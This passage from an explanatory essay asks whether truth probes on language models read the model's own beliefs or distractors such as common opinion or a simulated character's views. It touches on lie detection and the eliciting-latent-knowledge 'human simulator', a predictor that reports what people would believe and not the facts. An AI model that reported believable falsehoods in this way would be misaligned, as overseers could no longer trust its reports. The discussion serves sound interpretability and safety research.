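This example is weaker than it looks, because the probe would have to apply one rule to statements and a different rule to negations. A probe that checked every sentence for being both true and commonly believed would fail the test, which requires the scores for a statement and its negation to add up to 1. An obscure truth would score 0 because few people believe it, and its negation would score 0 because it is false. A probe that checked only for common belief would come closer to passing, since people who believe a statement usually reject its negation.

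Testing a probe on "and" statements can also show that it tracks common belief. Suppose Ann believes both A and B, Ben believes only A, and Cara believes only B. Most of the group believes A and most believes B, but only Ann believes "A and B". A probe for majority opinion would therefore accept both claims and reject their combination, and a researcher could notice this without knowing whether either claim is true. But a probe for Ann's opinion would pass this test and further tests of logical consistency, because her beliefs are consistent. Levinstein and Herrmann include "believed by person X" in their list of rival properties.

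They also warn against treating a probe's probability as the model's degree of confidence. For example, an investor whose uncle is always wrong about share prices can make excellent forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions. But the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts, and he buys shares according to his own. Similarly, a probe can turn information in the activations into accurate probabilities that the model never uses. CCS adds another distortion because its confidence term pushes the probe towards certainty even if the model is unsure.

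### Whether a text predictor can have beliefs

These problems would be beside the point if language models could not have beliefs at all. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a language model is a "stochastic parrot", which combines word sequences without any reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Levinstein and Herrmann interpret the shared argument roughly like this:

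1. A language model only predicts which words come next.
2. A system that only predicts words has no use for the difference between true and false.
3. Belief requires sensitivity to that difference.
4. Therefore a language model has no beliefs.

They reject the claim that truth is useless for predicting text. An investor who cares only about profit may still form beliefs about companies, because accurate beliefs help make money. Distinguishing true from false could likewise help a model predict text. Ravfogel and colleagues' small transformers, for example, learned to separate true from false sequences when doing so reduced their prediction error.

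This reply shows only that models could have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann note that some environments put little or no pressure on a system to form accurate beliefs, and conclude that whether models have them is mostly an empirical question. The small transformers are consistent with this, because the separation never appeared when every training sequence was true. Levinstein and Herrmann also leave unanswered one of the sceptics' worries, that models predict text without any model of the world.

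In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says critics misread his sentence about sequence prediction, which he wishes he had worded more carefully. He is asking when the word "belief" is appropriate, not claiming that prediction excludes belief. He thinks the word applies most naturally to creatures that act and change what they do when they find something out. A person can walk over to a pot, look inside and report whether it is full, but a simple chatbot can't. He thinks the word needs fewer caveats as systems gain the ability to see, retrieve web pages, run code or control a robot.

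On Shanahan's view, even a perfect truth direction wouldn't give a bare language model beliefs in the full sense, because the model does nothing until somebody builds it into a larger system. But he accepts that such a model encodes knowledge. That may be enough for someone building a lie detector, in which case much of this dispute doesn't affect whether truth probes are useful.

### The beliefs of simulated characters

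If one consistent person's opinion can pass any test of logic, so can a consistent character's. Farquhar and colleagues use this point to argue that better unsupervised methods would still fail:

1. Capable models can represent what other people and characters believe.
2. A character's beliefs can obey the same rules of consistency as the model's own.
3. Therefore a method that looks only for consistency can find a character's beliefs instead of the model's.

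The argument is sound but limited, because real characters are often inconsistent and a strict enough test would exclude the inconsistent ones. Farquhar and colleagues present the prediction about future methods as speculation. Their experiments with Alice only partly support it, because some of the probes may have been matching words.

Labels can rule out many of the characters a model represents. Suppose there are 1,000 characters, and each gets 90% of the labelled questions right and makes mistakes independently of the others. On average, about 5 of them would get the first 50 questions all right, and probably none would get all of the first 100 right. Less accurate characters, such as a medieval physician, would be ruled out sooner. But no number of labels would rule out a character who is right about everything people can check, which is the human simulator again. Labels therefore leave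 only the best-informed characters, whose views are also the hardest to distinguish from the truth.

Causal tests could narrow the candidates further. If a direction represents Alice's opinion, shifting the activations along it should change what Alice says but not what Bob says. If it represents what the model itself treats as true, the shift should affect every speaker, depending on the speaker's aims. Shifting a claim toward true should lead an honest character to assert it and a liar who knows the facts to deny it. The test would need many speakers. A chat model nearly always answers as the same assistant, so in ordinary conversations a direction for that assistant's opinion would affect almost everything the model writes, much as a direction for the model's own belief would.

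### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein's later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four criteria for calling something inside a model a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The table applies them to one direction that Marks and Tegmark found in LLaMA-2-13B by taking the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, using plain and negated statements about cities.

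| Criterion | What it requires | Evidence for this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is right about claims the model should know | 96% on negated Spanish translations |
| Coherence | It respects "not", "and" and "or", and rewording doesn't change it | It handles "not" on a new subject |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading it works in every subject | It works for both cities and Spanish vocabulary |
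| Use | The model relies on it as it would rely on a belief | Shifts had effects of 0.85 and 0.97 on true/false answers |

Accuracy is a criterion because true beliefs are supposed to explain why a model does well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare it to Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which holds that someone interpreting an unknown language has to start by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. The direction clearly meets the accuracy criterion for simple statements.

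The evidence for coherence is less complete. A coherent direction should give the same score to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". High accuracy on negations doesn't show that a direction does this. Perfect coherence would be too strict a requirement, since people don't have it either. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) finds little exact coherence in models' judgements and also treats coherence as a matter of degree.

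On uniformity, Herrmann and Levinstein count Marks and Tegmark's results as weak evidence against a single belief representation, because plain and negated city statements had different truth directions. That evidence is weaker against the direction in the table, which works on both. But Herrmann and Levinstein say a direction whose sign flips from one subject to another would not be uniform. Lampinen and colleagues found almost exactly this kind of flip in Gemma, where the scores reversed for chakras but not for general facts. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs should also stay stable over a conversation.

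The uncle's reversed forecasts failed the criterion of use. The direction does well on this criterion, but only in prompts that ask the model to label a statement true or false. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a broader test, in which someone who wants to stay dry in the rain asks whether to bring an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If shifting the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end leads it to recommend the newspaper, the model was using that belief to give advice. The criteria have to be applied together, because on use alone Marks and Tegmark's likelihood direction would also look like a belief.

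A direction that represents informed human opinion could meet all four criteria. It would be accurate on every claim people can check, coherent and uniform if the imagined expert's views were, and useful for predicting what people write. The criteria therefore don't solve the human simulator problem by themselves. The use criterion comes closest to solving it, if the test involves something that depends on the facts and not on what anyone thinks. In the vault example, the fake footage might stop after an hour. Changing the predictor's representation of where the diamond is should change the footage it predicts after that point, while changing its representation of what the guards think should not, unless the guards act on what they think. A language model could be tested similarly on the results of experiments that surprised the experts, provided the results weren't in its training data.

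### One believer or many roles

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a model doesn't have the single set of beliefs that all this assumes. On this view, a language model continues a text in whatever way fits the characters in it, and a chatbot's helpful assistant is one more character. The assistant can act as though it has beliefs, but the system that produces it has none.

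They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A chatbot "thinks of" an object, answers yes-or-no questions about it and then reveals it. If the player regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits every answer, which suggests that it never settled on one and that a probe for the secret object would have no definite object to detect.

Facts differ from secret objects in this respect. Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot that says France are the World Cup champions because its training ended before Argentina won in 2022. They expect it to give much the same answer each time, because the outdated information is in its weights, whereas a chatbot that is making things up would vary its answers. Their view allows for information that many characters share, and a truth probe might read that information even if nobody behind the roles believes it.

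Shanahan and colleagues apply this view mainly to base models and say that further training may blur the line between the system and its characters. Evidence from role-play in chat models is mixed. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand for what their probes and behavioural tests measure, and acknowledge that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead.

Recent behavioural evidence suggests that capable models act as if they had one belief about a given question, at least in ordinary prompts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social science experiment turned out. For each case they asked 16 questions, including requests for a probability, decisions and bets. They then tested whether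 a single hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all the answers. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they assumed

$$\mathrm{logit}\,\Pr(\text{yes} \mid z) = a_j + b_j\,\mathrm{logit}(z)$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(z)$ is the log of the odds $z/(1-z)$, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ describe how belief affects that decision. With $a_j = 0$ and $b_j = 4$, for instance, a belief of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of "yes" and a belief of 0.6 gives about 84%.

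For the most capable models, a number inferred from one kind of answer ranked the other kind correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers per case did not detectably improve the results. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. These results weaken that doubt for capable models.

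Smolin and Wilder's results don't show whose beliefs they inferred. They didn't compare different characters, and a model that always gave a careful doctor's opinion would look just as consistent. They also found that a model's inferred belief changed as it reasoned, so they think it is sometimes better to assign beliefs to a particular run of a model than to the model in general. A truth direction could likewise describe only what one run treats as true at one point in a conversation.

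### From a probe to a concept

A probe that turns out to have learned a distractor doesn't show that the model has no concept of truth, because the problem may be with the probe. On the film reviews with random words, for example, Laurito and colleagues' supervised probe succeeded on the same model where CCS failed. Levinstein and Herrmann likewise don't treat their failed probes as evidence that models lack beliefs. Even if every linear probe failed, the information could be in a form that needs a more complicated probe, or spread over several layers. Repeated failures with good labels and varied methods would make it less likely that the model has a concept of truth, particularly if it also answered badly, but they wouldn't rule it out.

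Good transfer also doesn't establish that the concept a probe reads matches the human one. ARC describes the core difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a person's. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, a person thinks of a diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor only represents what is at each point in space. Translation is easy in normal cases, because it only requires checking which of the person's categories a location belongs to. But if a thief replaced the diamond one grain at a time, the predictor could represent every grain correctly without representing anything that determines whether it is still "the diamond". A probe that had worked on every ordinary theft might then give either answer.

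Truth directions could differ from the human concept in the same way. One model might represent whether a statement is strictly true, and another whether it is accurate enough for ordinary purposes. Probes on the two models would do equally well on statements about cities, translations and sums, and would transfer equally well between these topics. They would classify "France is hexagonal" differently, but researchers leave such statements out of their datasets because they can't agree on the label.

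A model could also sort true statements from false ones without having a concept of truth. Young children believe that it is raining before they can think about whether a belief is true. A probe that separates true from false statements is evidence of something like the child's belief that it is raining. Evidence for a concept of truth would have to come from how the model reasons about truth, for instance whether it treats "what the witness said is true" as a reason to accept whatever the witness said.
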